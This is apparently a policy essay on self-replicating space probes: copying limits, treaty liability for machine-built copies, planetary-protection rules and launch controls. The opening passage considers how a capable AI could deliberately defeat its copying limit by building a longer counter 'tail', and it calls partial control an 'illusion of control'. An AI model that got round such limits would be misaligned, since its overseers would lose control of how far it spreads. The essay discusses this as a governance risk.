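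One compromise would be to let each machine learn but build its copies from the original description, so that they would not inherit what it had learned. Each copy would then have to rediscover how to work with local material, and a single machine might still change a great deal over a working life of centuries.

A capable AI could also defeat a limit deliberately. The tail in Ellery's design is a row of magnetic cores, and a factory that makes its own memory can make more of them. The small fixed networks he proposes could not work out that a longer tail would allow more copies, but an AI able to redesign a refinery probably could. Ellery says that a probe needs AI capable enough to operate it but constrained enough to do no harm. A counter would provide that constraint only if the AI could not or would not alter the equipment that builds the tail.

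Ellery and Eiben doubt that designers could let machines learn and evolve while keeping full control of them. They consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives "an illusion of control". That warning seems too strong for a small lunar fleet with ten generations, fixed networks and imported salt, where even an imperfect counter would probably never fail. It fits a galactic fleet much better, where the same counter would fail hundreds of thousands of times and nobody on Earth would know for years.

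## Who answers in law for a machine built in space by another machine?

If a copying limit fails and the extra machines cause damage, the victims will want someone to pay for it. No tribunal has dealt with a self-replicating machine, so lawyers would have to apply rules that States wrote for ordinary spacecraft.

Suppose a company licensed by State A lands a seed on an asteroid. The seed builds a copy from local rock, which builds a second, which builds a third. This third-generation machine leaves for another asteroid and hits a spacecraft belonging to State B. For simplicity, assume that the seed was launched from A's territory, that A entered it in its register of space objects, and that both States have joined the relevant treaties.

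The United Nations (2002) has published the texts of the space treaties in one volume. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains the general principles, and 118 States have joined it (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*). The Liability Convention of 1972 covers compensation, and the Registration Convention of 1975 covers records of what States have launched. The Moon Agreement of 1979 also applies to asteroids, but few States have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

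### May the company use up an asteroid?

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space, including asteroids, free for all States to explore and use. State A therefore needs no other State's permission to send the seed, and the article makes no exception for machines that copy themselves. But State B has the same freedom, including free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and could hardly exercise that freedom on an asteroid covered with A's machines.

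Article II bars States from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so A cannot acquire the asteroid by filling it with factories. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by the institute's working group on AI, gives the similar example that a State could not use AI to close part of a celestial body to others.

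A replicating factory would strain this rule more than a mine would. An asteroid 100 metres across weighs about a million tonnes. If all of it were usable, a 100-tonne factory could turn about four-fifths of it into more factories in 13 doublings. State A's company would then claim to own most of the asteroid's material, even though State A had never claimed the asteroid itself.

Whether the company may take any of the material is disputed. On a strict reading, "any other means" in Article II covers extraction too. On the other reading, Article II protects the place but not material removed from it, much as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, adopt the second reading. The International Institute of Space Law counted 43 signatories in 2024, all of which affirm that extraction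 does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil have also passed laws that authorise private extraction.

If they are right, the company owns the iron it refines and probably the copies it makes from that iron. But the word "inherently" allows for cases in which extraction is appropriation, and consuming a whole asteroid would be an obvious candidate.

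The Moon Agreement is stricter. It calls the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars anyone from owning them while they are "in place". Its parties must set up an international regime to govern exploitation of these resources when it is about to become feasible. Until then, they may use minerals during scientific work in quantities "appropriate for the support of their missions". That limit is workable for a rover that needs oxygen or fuel, but unclear for a mission whose purpose is to replicate. The same rules apply to asteroids and other bodies in the solar system, but they bind only the few States that have joined.

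A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is seeking common ground on space resources. Under a five-year plan that runs to 2027, it aims to recommend non-binding principles. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that the General Assembly's 2024 Pact for the Future also encourages States to discuss new frameworks for space resources in that committee. For now, State A could license the seed under its own reading of Article II, and State B could object under a different one.

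### Who has to supervise the copies?

International law does not normally hold a State responsible for what private companies do. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is an exception. It makes a State responsible for "national activities in outer space" whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and it requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State" for the company's work.

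The duty to supervise under Article VI is the strongest legal link between A and the third copy, because it applies to activities rather than launched objects. A licensed the company to build copies, so the duty should cover the third copy even if it does not count as a "space object". Article VI has no end date or exception for later generations. If A stopped supervising once the seed had landed, it would arguably be in breach before any collision.

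The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor "the appropriate State", as the International Institute of Space Law's working group points out. Most legal scholars take the appropriate State to be at least the one with jurisdiction over the space object. This is close to circular for the third copy, because jurisdiction normally comes from registration and A may not have registered it. The company's licence would be a better reason for treating A as the appropriate State.

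Scholars also disagree about how much a State answers for. On the narrower view, A only has to ensure that the company complies with the treaty. On the wider view, which the working group says most scholars favour, A is fully responsible for the company's activities in space. If the company secretly removed the seed's copying limit despite A's careful supervision, A might have done its duty on the narrower view but would still be responsible on the wider one.

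The working group could not agree on whether another State, C, could be responsible if the seed's AI came from a developer there. One member argued that it could, since C is probably the only State able to supervise the developer's updates and maintenance. Others thought responsibility should rest with the State that deploys and controls the machine. The case against holding C responsible gets stronger if later copies stop accepting updates or rewrite their own description, because the developer then has no more control over them than anyone else.

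### Is the copy a "space object"?

Responsibility under Article VI matters when someone has broken a rule. Article VII places liability, the duty to pay for damage, on the launching State. A State qualifies if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If more than one State qualifies, B can claim the full amount from any of those liable. A is clearly a launching State for the seed and would remain one even if the company sold the seed to a foreign buyer after launch.

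Liability for the third copy is harder to assign because nobody launched it from Earth. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty covers damage by an object launched into outer space or by its component parts. The Liability Convention does not fully define "space object", stating only that the term includes component parts, the launch vehicle and the vehicle's parts.

B's best argument from the text comes from Article VIII, on ownership, which refers to "objects launched into outer space, including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". Read literally, this means that an object constructed on an asteroid counts as an object launched into outer space. The General Assembly's 1963 declaration, on which the treaty is based, has a very similar sentence without the words about landing and construction, so the drafters must have added them deliberately. A could reply that the drafters were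 probably thinking of a base assembled from parts brought from Earth, and that they put these words in a sentence about ownership, not in Article VII.

B might also argue that the company launched the copy by sending it off from the asteroid. None of the treaties requires a launch to start on Earth, and the Moon Agreement expressly allows States to launch space objects from the Moon. State A would then be the launching State because the company acted under its authority, or because the factory on the asteroid was A's "facility". A could object that an asteroid is already in outer space, so nobody can launch anything *into* outer space from it. This objection is stronger under Article VII than under the Liability Convention, which defines a launching State by "the launching of a space object" and does not mention where the object goes.

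B's case is much easier to make if the copy contains parts from Earth. Each copy of Borgue and Hein's small probe would need about 23 kilograms of them, including its computer. Those parts left Earth on a rocket launched from A's territory, and component parts count as space objects. B could therefore claim that the computer, an object launched from Earth, steered the copy into B's spacecraft. This argument weakens as closure rises and copies need fewer parts from Earth, and it fails at full closure, when they need none. A launching State is therefore hardest to identify for the machines that people could not stop by withholding microchips.

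Even then, B could blame the seed, which is certainly a space object, whatever the copy's status. The Liability Convention covers damage "caused by" a space object without specifying how direct the cause has to be. The copy in the collision was built three generations after the seed, and each machine in that line did what the company had designed it to do. Causation would be harder to establish after a thousand generations, or if a copying error had changed the machine's behaviour.

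To interpret the word "procures", the International Institute of Space Law's working group went back to the negotiations on the Liability Convention, in which the United States proposed to include any State that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took this to mean sharing in the decision to launch and in a substantial part of the project, but not merely manufacturing the object. On that reading, a State that had to approve each copy's departure would be more clearly liable than one that let the machines decide. A State worried about compensation would then have a reason to give up that control, even though it makes recall easier.

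The Liability Convention's text leaves a gap here, but a tribunal would probably be reluctant to let State A avoid liability by licensing a machine to build the next machine. The Convention's stated purpose is to give victims full and equitable compensation, and A's reading would leave State B with nobody to claim from.

### Who must register, control and own the copy?

Under the Registration Convention, a launching State must register any space object launched "into Earth orbit or beyond". If the third copy is a space object and A is its launching State, A must register it and every other copy that flies. A must also send the UN Secretary-General each object's designation, date and place of launch, general function and basic orbital details. These include the highest and lowest points of its orbit around the Earth, but a machine travelling between asteroids has no such orbit.

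A fleet that had doubled ten times would need 1,024 entries, including one for the seed. State A cannot register copies it does not know about, so each new machine would have to report its own completion. A simpler option is for State A to report the copies as additions to the seed's entry, since the convention allows a State to send the UN additional information about objects already on its register. This option does not depend on settling what the copies are.

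Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the State that has registered a launched object retains "jurisdiction and control" over it. If A has registered the copy, B would normally need A's consent to capture it or switch it off. If nobody has registered it, B may feel freer to disable it but will have more trouble finding someone to pay for the damage. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega write that it is similarly unclear who has the authority to remove space debris, because the treaties do not define it.

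Parties to the Moon Agreement retain jurisdiction over their vehicles, equipment and installations on a celestial body, and the provision does not mention registration. A copy working on an asteroid would fit that description more easily than it fits Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

Under Article VIII, an owner also does not lose an object because it is in space, on a celestial body, or back on Earth. This rule preserves existing ownership but does not determine who first owned a machine made from rock that belonged to nobody. The answer depends on the dispute over extraction. If the company lawfully acquired the metal, it presumably owns the copy. Otherwise its title is doubtful, and A might even deny that the copy belongs to anyone. That denial would not free A from liability, because liability depends on who launched an object, not on who owns it.

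### What would B have to prove?

Suppose a tribunal accepts that the copy is A's space object. B's task then depends on what the copy damaged and where.

| What the copy damages | Basis for a claim | Does B have to prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| People or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight | Liability Convention, Article II | No |
| B's spacecraft, or people and property on board | Liability Convention, Article III | Yes |
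| An astronaut on a spacewalk | Outer Space Treaty, Article VII | Not specified |
| Asteroid material that B had hoped to mine | Probably none, since B does not own it | Not applicable |

Liability for damage on the ground is absolute. If the copy fell on a town in B, A would have to pay however careful it had been, unless B's own gross negligence or deliberate act had contributed. A partial precedent is the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid about half of what Canada had claimed.

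For the collision in space, A is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". The convention does not define fault, and B has to prove it. The International Institute of Space Law's working group notes that, even with ordinary satellites, it is often impossible to establish exactly what led to the damage. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither country brought a claim under the convention.

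The proof is harder when the machine is autonomous. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe the "black box" problem, in which investigators can see what information an AI received and what it did, but not how it got from one to the other. If the AI has adapted since its release, they may be unable to tell whether its decision came from its original design or from later learning. With the third copy, they would also have to consider a copying error in any of three generations.

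But B does not have to show that the AI was at fault, because an AI is not a person in law and the convention covers the fault of the State and the people it answers for. The working group suggests that the fault may lie in how people programmed, tested or deployed the system. B could try to show that the company never tested whether copies would shut down on command, or that A ignored reports of copies going off course.

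Known failure rates could also help B. If the company released so many probes that the copying limit was practically certain to fail in at least one, it could hardly argue that the failure was unforeseeable. B would have a much weaker argument that the release was careless if the fleet was so small that the limit would probably never fail. Either way, B would have to show that the failed limit led to the collision, perhaps because the copy would not otherwise have existed.

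State A might instead blame the AI's developer in State C. The treaties leave open whether A answers for that developer, but B could reply that the company was careless to release a system without testing it properly. The working group also reports a simpler view, that an AI malfunction is much like any other software fault and ordinary product liability law can deal with it. The Liability Convention lets victims sue in the launching State's courts, but B cannot pursue a claim there and under the convention at the same time.

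B would need evidence for any of this, and most of it would be in the company's files. The Outer Space Treaty helps only a little. Under Article XI, A must inform the public and the UN about its activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Under Article XII, States may visit each other's installations and vehicles on celestial bodies if they give notice and allow visits in return. The article does not require a vehicle to have come from Earth, so it should cover copies on the asteroid. It does not cover copies in flight, and B would need a way to reach the asteroid.

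### What legal studies of AI in space recommend

A working group of the International Institute of Space Law recommends treating AI software as a component part of a space object, so that damage caused by the software would clearly be damage caused by the object. The group also suggests borrowing from aviation and maritime law. Operators would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance, and an international fund would cover damage beyond the insured amount. The institute presents the group's report as a contribution to the debate, not as its official position.

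These changes would help B considerably, because its claim would no longer depend on explaining what the AI had done. But insurance would work only for a fleet of limited size. An insurer might price cover for ten copies or a thousand, but not for a number nobody could cap. A fund would have the same problem if it had to cover every later generation.

The group also recommends that liability pass to the new operator when someone buys an AI-controlled satellite in orbit. That makes sense for a satellite, whose buyer controls what it does next. But the first owner of a replicating seed could choose a risky design, sell the seed before its copies multiplied, and leave liability for the damage with a buyer who could not pay. Under the present rule, the original launching State remains liable for the seed, which gives it a lasting interest in the design.

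The group comes closest to discussing replication in its chapter on the treaties, where it imagines an AI that decides a new satellite is needed, orders its manufacture, chooses a launch date and buys the launch. The AI would still need a factory and a launch company, whose contracts and records could help B find the launching State. The group is confident that victims will always be able to identify at least one launching State, most easily the one that registered the object. An unregistered copy that left an asteroid would not fit that assumption. The group does expect the rule on AI software to need revisiting once AI can act "beyond the control of parent space objects".

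Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's study for UNIDIR concerns security and does not discuss replication. Its examples include a satellite that hits another after its AI misjudges the path of some debris and makes an unnecessary manoeuvre. They think amending the space treaties for AI would be politically and practically difficult. They suggest adaptive rules that States would review at set times, more use of forecasting to prepare for new problems, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new technology under supervision with some requirements relaxed. In 2024 the United Kingdom funded three companies to try such a sandbox for spacecraft that approach and work close to other objects.

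A sandbox could suit an early replicator that still needs chips from Earth, because the supervisors could end the trial by withholding them. It would be a poor way to test a machine with full closure, because the test itself might cause the release that everyone wanted to avoid.

### Is the treaty too weak?

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan call the Outer Space Treaty "ultimately a weak legal instrument". It has no real means of enforcing its rules or definitively settling disputes, so it relies on its members' goodwill. They also argue that the US government is yielding to private companies in its supervision under Article VI. If they are right, B has a serious problem in the case of the third copy, because its strongest legal argument is A's duty to supervise, which only A can carry out.

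The procedure for claims supports their view. B would first present its claim through diplomatic channels. If the two States had not settled within a year of B notifying A that it had submitted its evidence, either could request a three-member Claims Commission. Appointing the members could take another six months, and the commission would normally have a year to decide. Its decision would bind A only if both States had agreed to that. Otherwise it would be a recommendation, which they would have to consider in good faith.

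This process could therefore take two and a half years. If the machines doubled in number every year, there would be more than five times as many by the end. Even a binding award would only compensate B for its spacecraft, since the commission has no power to order A to stop the copying. General international law requires a State to end a continuing breach of its obligations, but B would have to find a court with jurisdiction over A, and A would have to be able to stop the machines. A State can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

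Bratu and Azcárate Ortega emphasise that the rights, duties and limits in the existing treaties apply to the use of AI in space, even though the treaties do not mention AI. The same is true of replication. The treaties already require State A to authorise the company, supervise the copies and answer for damage on the ground. Under Article IX, it must also have due regard for other States' interests and consult them before an activity that could cause harmful interference.

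These duties are most useful before the seed leaves Earth, when A can still refuse a licence or demand more tests. They are much less useful afterwards, because a slow claim for money is a poor remedy for a problem that keeps growing. The criticism of weak enforcement is therefore more serious for a replicator than for a satellite, which can usually cause only limited damage. Barentine and Venkatesan nevertheless consider the treaty the best option so far, and replacing it would require agreement among States that still dispute who may own a piece of an asteroid.

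States could settle the copy's legal status without amending a treaty. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega mention unilateral declarations as one way for a State to clarify how the law applies to AI in space. State A could declare that it will treat every descendant of a registered seed as its space object and itself as the launching State. If any descendant hit State B's spacecraft, B would then know to claim from A, although it would still have to prove fault. Because A might not be able to control how many machines it was liable for, it would have a strong reason to insist on a low copying limit.

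## Do planetary-protection rules cover machines that multiply?

Space agencies already have rules for microbes that could reach another world and multiply there. A spacecraft has to meet most of these rules before launch, when a State has the most control over it. But a self-replicating probe could be free of microbes and still cover an asteroid with copies of itself.

### What Article IX requires

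The legal basis for these rules is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced by ILA American Branch (2023), the US arm of the International Law Association. States must conduct all their space activities with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. When they explore celestial bodies, they must avoid "harmful contamination" and prevent extraterrestrial matter from causing adverse changes on Earth. A State must also consult others before going ahead with an activity, its own or a company's, if it has reason to believe the activity could harmfully interfere with their peaceful work in space. A State that expects such interference from someone else's plans may request a consultation.

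Suppose again that State A licenses a seed and State B has spacecraft nearby. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, reads Article IX as a firm duty to consult that gives no State a veto. B could therefore insist on consultation but could not block the launch. If A refused to consult, B could turn to the UN Charter's dispute-settlement procedures.

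The duty to consult depends on interference with other States' activities, so it may not apply to a seed bound for an asteroid that nobody else is using. The tenth generation of copies might interfere with B's activities, but nobody would know before launch where those copies would go. B's best argument is that A planned the whole programme, including the later generations, and should consult about all of it.

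The duty to avoid contamination has a different gap, because it mentions only studies and exploration, while due regard applies to the "exploration and use" of space. A company could argue that its factory uses an asteroid without exploring it. That argument is poor for a probe that has to survey each asteroid before mining it, but better for a factory that stays where it lands.

The treaty does not define "harmful contamination". A report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, traces this part of the treaty to worries about physical interference and contamination from nuclear weapons. States have mostly applied the phrase to microbes and organic chemicals. Some writers want a broader meaning. Williamson (2010), in *A Pragmatic Approach to the "Harmful Contamination" Concept*, argues that the concept should also protect unique landforms, and *Beyond Planetary Protection?*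 proposes Article IX as a foundation for environmental law in space.

Replicators that stripped an asteroid would probably breach the article if it is read broadly. But contamination normally means adding something unwanted, and mining removes material. B would have a stronger case if it complained about the waste heaps, dust and dead machines the copies left behind.

### COSPAR's categories

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns the general duty into detailed guidelines. The current version, COSPAR (2026), dates from January 2026 and sorts missions by destination and by what they do there.

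| Category | Missions | Main guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io or some stony asteroids | No limits on microbes |
| II | Any mission to the Moon, Venus, comets, carbon-rich asteroids or the giant planets | Short reports, often with a list of organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars or icy worlds | Limits on accidental impact or contamination, and assembly in a cleanroom |
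| IV | Landers on Mars or icy worlds | Limits on microbes or on the chance of contamination, with sterilisation of some parts if needed |
| V | Missions returning to Earth or the Moon, in addition to their outbound category | Sealed containment if the material might hold life, otherwise nothing more |

Icy worlds are round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. The main change in 2026 was a single set of guidelines for all of them, including Jupiter's moon Europa and the dwarf planet Ceres. Landers on these bodies now fall into Category IV unless their operators can justify Category II.

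Mars has the most specific limits. A lander that isn't looking for life may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores in total and 300,000 on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. "Spores" here are microbes that survive 15 minutes at 80°C and then grow on a nutrient plate within 72 hours. Because of the 300,000 limit, a lander with 1,500 square metres of surface could average only 200 per square metre. If the lander is looking for living organisms, the surface limit falls to 30 spores, either for the whole lander or for the equipment that handles samples.

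COSPAR may soon let operators of Mars missions model how contamination might occur instead of counting spores. They would have to show that its probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per mission over 50 years. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the panel endorsed this option on 29 September 2026. The COSPAR Bureau still has to approve the change, and COSPAR presents the January version of its policy as current.

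NASA is moving in the same direction. A directive from its administrator, Jared Isaacman, adopts the same limit as a baseline and requests recommendations for all solar-system bodies by December 2026 (reproduced in Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). Missions that search for life keep their existing requirements. According to the directive, COSPAR originally chose 1 in 10,000 because of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. The number therefore reflects old technology more than a judgement about acceptable risk.

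### Who has to follow the policy?

COSPAR describes its policy as voluntary and "non-legally binding". IDA explains that following the policy is an accepted way to comply with Article IX but not a legal requirement. A State that ignored the policy would not automatically breach the treaty, but it would have to show that it had avoided harmful contamination another way.

Agencies make the guidelines binding on their own missions. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021) are mandatory for NASA employees. A technical standard adds the details, and NASA applies it to contractors, grant recipients and partners only as far as their contracts or agreements require. These rules would not bind a company that flew a replicator with its own money and had no agreement with NASA, so its government would have to impose similar conditions.

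An agency can also change its rules much more easily than States can amend a treaty. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, a January 2026 presentation (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026), listed NASA's directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled. The robotic provisions were due to expire on 24 September 2026.

The best-known private case is Beresheet, a lunar lander built for the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. A SpaceX rocket launched it from Florida in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon in April. The lander carried an archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, a US non-profit, which had added thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years without water. Nova Spivack, the foundation's co-founder, said afterwards that the foundation had not disclosed the tardigrades before launch. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to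 have penalised anyone.

The tardigrades aboard Beresheet probably broke no numerical limit, although people often cite the case as proof that nobody can enforce planetary protection against private companies. The Moon was in Category II, which requires reports but sets no limit on organisms. Under the 2026 policy, a lander outside the Moon's polar and permanently shadowed regions only has to list volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products. Dried animals sealed in resin are none of these, so even an honest report might not mention them.

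The case does show that a private group can get an undisclosed payload past a lander's operator, a launch company and two governments. A 100-tonne seed would be much harder to hide than a few thousand tardigrades, but an undisclosed change to its software could remove a copying limit without adding any mass.

### A sterile probe on an asteroid

COSPAR sets no limit on contamination for stony asteroids of the type in Category I, so a seed carrying no living organisms could land on one and, with its copies, consume the whole asteroid. The policy is inconsistent about paperwork for Category I, since one table lists mission documentation and another lists none. Metallic asteroids are in neither of the named asteroid groups, but COSPAR expects most small bodies to fall into Category I or II.

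Replication would probably start on asteroids and moons, where planetary-protection rules are weakest. Ellery assumes that probes would go there first because the raw materials are common and easy to reach.

For a mission to a carbon-rich asteroid, which falls in Category II, the operator should also list the organic materials on board. Borgue and Hein's probe would make an organic binder there for its metal clay, and Ellery's factory would make silicone. COSPAR's definition of organic material covers both, but a list drawn up before launch could not show how much the copies would eventually produce.

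Under COSPAR's stated aim, which is broader than its guidelines, missions must not compromise research into the origin of life or the chemistry that led to it. A fleet that refined every accessible carbon-rich asteroid would destroy much of the evidence, even if it carried no organisms from Earth. An objector could cite that aim against the fleet, but the policy does not limit how much rock a mission may process.

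Planetary-protection rules for Mars might apply even to a probe bound only for asteroids. Borgue and Hein's probe would use planets' gravity to change course, and any mission that might accidentally hit Mars has to consider the limits for orbiters. If a mission does not meet the limits on spores, the chance of any part of it hitting Mars must be at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and 5% in the next 30. These limits are reasonable for a single spacecraft, but if 1,024 machines each had a 1% chance of hitting Mars, about ten would be expected to hit it.

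### Mars and Europa

A sterile seed landing on Mars would be in Category IV and would easily meet the limits on spores. Its operators would still need cleanroom assembly, a microbe count, a list of organic materials and an analysis of the chance of contamination. In practice, they could reduce the number of microbes but could not prove that none remained. *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026) describes how NASA prepared its Perseverance rover by wiping hardware with alcohol, heating suitable parts to 110–200°C and treating some components with hydrogen peroxide vapour.

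Suppose a 100-tonne seed arrived on Mars with 300,000 spores on its surfaces, and the number of machines then doubled ten times. If the spores spread evenly among the machines and did not multiply, each of the 1,024 machines would carry about 293. The total would remain 300,000, within the limit, while the mass of machinery on Mars rose from 100 tonnes to more than 100,000.

The rules do cover one side effect of such growth, the creation of places where terrestrial organisms are likely to replicate. COSPAR sets stricter limits for these "Special Regions", using a temperature above −28°C and enough available water as the threshold for replication. A factory could create one by heating icy ground, and COSPAR says that regions created by spacecraft need case-by-case evaluation. Each new factory might create another, so an operator would have good reason to assess the whole fleet before launching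 the seed.

The rules for Europa, which has an ocean under its ice, come closest to counting machinery. To move a mission to Category II, its operator must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of "any component of the spacecraft" reaching an environment warmer than −28°C over 1,000 years. COSPAR thinks this would be very difficult for Europa, which may have pockets of water near the surface. A replicating probe that dug into the ice would almost certainly remain in Category IV.

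The main test in Category IV is the chance of introducing a living organism, so a sterile probe would pass no matter how far its machines dug. In 1,000 years, a seed with Freitas's doubling time of 53.7 years would produce about 400,000 machines if supplies lasted. They could spread hardware through Europa's ocean and damage any life there without introducing microbes.

A copy that travelled from Mars to the Moon would face stricter rules. Category V protects the Earth and Moon together, and any unsterilised hardware that has touched Mars must be contained for the return. COSPAR also recommends keeping a returned sample contained if scientists find a "non-terrestrial replicating entity" in it. A machine built on Mars fits those words well, though they are plainly meant to guard against alien life.

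### What counts as one mission?

COSPAR recommends that operators submit their plans before launch, report within six months after launch, and report again within a year after the mission ends. A replicating mission may have no clear end. If the seed wears out after making two copies, its operator could file a final report while the copies are still multiplying, or claim that the report is not yet due.

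The proposed probability limit raises the same problem. If the number of machines doubled every two years, as in the NASA team's lunar factory, one seed would become about 34 million machines after 25 doublings, or fifty years. A model of contamination from the seed over that period would have to include all of them, which would make it far more informative than a spore count at launch.

However, each copy would have its own allowance if it counted as a new mission. A thousand machines that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars would together have a chance of about 10%. Keeping the whole fleet within 1 in 10,000 would require a chance of about 1 in 10 million per machine.

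The January 2026 policy has one rule that could prevent this. Where no more specific number applies, the chance "that a planetary body will be contaminated" during the period of protection should be at most 1 in 1,000. Read literally, this limit applies to the body rather than to each mission, so ten machines with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each would reach it. COSPAR could make this explicit for replicators by requiring operators to count all descendants together. This modest change would not require classifying the machines themselves as contamination.

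### Should the machines themselves count as contamination?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to regulate replicating machines as contamination, though several writers want to extend planetary protection in other ways. NASA's *Putting the ethics into planetary protection* describes three scientists who want the rules to consider ethics as well as science. *Applied Astrobiology* (2025) argues that planetary protection and sustainability will need to be handled together once people live permanently beyond low Earth orbit. It lists allocating scarce local resources as one of the sustainability problems.

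Limits on places or materials would affect a replicator more directly. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) discusses planetary parks, areas set aside to balance commercial interests with preservation. The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people should exploit no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources. They chose a low share because exponential growth takes only three doublings to go from an eighth to everything. A fleet that doubled every two years would take six years.

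The case for including self-replicating machines is that, like microbes, a few can multiply into a large population that nobody can remove. When COSPAR decides whether a mission carries a significant risk, it considers whether organisms from Earth could "survive and replicate" at the destination. The same test could apply to machines, but it would nearly reverse the categories, because a metallic asteroid where bacteria could not grow is close to ideal for a self-replicating factory.

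COSPAR's use of probabilities would also transfer fairly well to self-replicating machines. Suppose regulators required the chance of uncontrolled copying to be at most 1 in 10,000 for a seed and all its descendants. With a copying limit that fails once per million copyings, Ellery's lunar fleet has about an 80% chance of at least one failure, far above that threshold. A fleet limited to ten generations, with two copies per machine, has a chance of about 0.2%, still 20 times too high. Adding an independent backup that fails equally rarely cuts the chance that both fail in the same copying to about 2 in a billion. Counting backups that broke unnoticed in earlier generations raises this to about 2 in 100 million, still far below the threshold. The rule would therefore favour small fleets with backups, though engineers would have to demonstrate the assumed failure rates. Regulators would also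 need a separate reason for choosing 1 in 10,000, since the limits of dry-heat sterilisation have nothing to do with copying.

One objection is that such a rule would turn a scientific safeguard into industrial regulation. COSPAR's panel includes engineers and lawyers as well as microbiologists, but its job is to protect the search for life and the Earth's biosphere. Its protection of Mars also lasts only 50 years from each launch, while a replicating fleet could cause problems for much longer. Deciding how much of an asteroid a company may turn into factories involves property, competition and industrial secrets, which the panel was not set up to judge.

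People also disagree about what should be done with other worlds. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) contrasts conservationist and constructivist approaches to planetary protection. Someone who sees an asteroid mainly as building material would regard the copies as the purpose of the mission. If COSPAR tried to settle that dispute by redefining contamination, it might lose some of the support it needs for its rules on microbes.

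Cost could add to the resistance. Blizovsky cites a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5% of the cost of landing the Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, and less than 1% for an orbiter. Testing a copying limit over millions of copies would cost far more. NASA already wants less prescriptive rules, and has set up an outside team, M-FORCE, to reassess the risk of contaminating Mars and whether NASA's cleaning procedures work.

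The other main objection is that a voluntary policy could not control a machine with such serious consequences. The Beresheet case supports this, because the system failed to detect even a payload that someone openly discussed a few months later. But a voluntary technical standard can still be useful, since NASA's contracts already turn COSPAR's guidelines into obligations and national licences could do the same for companies. Barentine and Venkatesan want environmental impact to be a condition of licensing or approval, which would cover damage by a sterile machine.

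A separate standard for replicators therefore seems better than a new definition of contamination. It could use COSPAR's probability limits and reporting, count all of a probe's descendants as part of one mission, and leave the rules on microbes unchanged. Engineers could write it without a new treaty, but a private company would have to follow it only if a State made it a condition of launch.

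## Could states stop or license the first launches?

A launch licence is the obvious place for a binding rule on replication, but governments would have other chances to act. A seed's builders need an AI system to run it, chips and other parts to put in it, and a rocket to carry it. After launch, a government can at least watch what the seed does.

| Control point | Who controls it now | What a regulator would see | When the lever is lost |
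|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | A few companies, largely by their own rules | Large data centres, but not what a model is for | When a suitable model exists |
| Chips and other imports | Manufacturers in a few countries, and the governments that control exports | Orders and shipments, if they are large | When machines make every part, or carry enough stock |
| Launch | The launch company and its government | The payload's mass, contents and declared purpose | When a seed that needs no more imports leaves Earth |
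| Tracking beyond Earth orbit | Space agencies, armed forces and astronomers, with nobody in overall charge | Radio signals, new structures and heat | When machines multiply faster than anyone can inspect or reach them |

AI development is the least useful of these. The AI for an asteroid mine may be much like the AI for a mine on Earth, and a simple replicator may not need a very capable system. Limits on future models also would not affect a suitable model that someone already has.

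Chips are easier to withhold. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so governments other than Washington could also refuse to supply them. But a thousand copies of Borgue and Hein's probe would need only about 23 tonnes of imports, which one large rocket could lift into orbit. Withholding chips also becomes less effective as closure rises and each copy needs fewer imports.

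States have the most control at launch, because every seed has to leave Earth on a rocket. In a podcast episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A 100-tonne seed would then have few other ways to leave Earth. But a 70-kilogram probe could fly on almost any rocket, and companies have gone abroad to launch before. In January 2018 the US company Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites from India after American regulators refused to authorise them. It later paid a $900,000 penalty.

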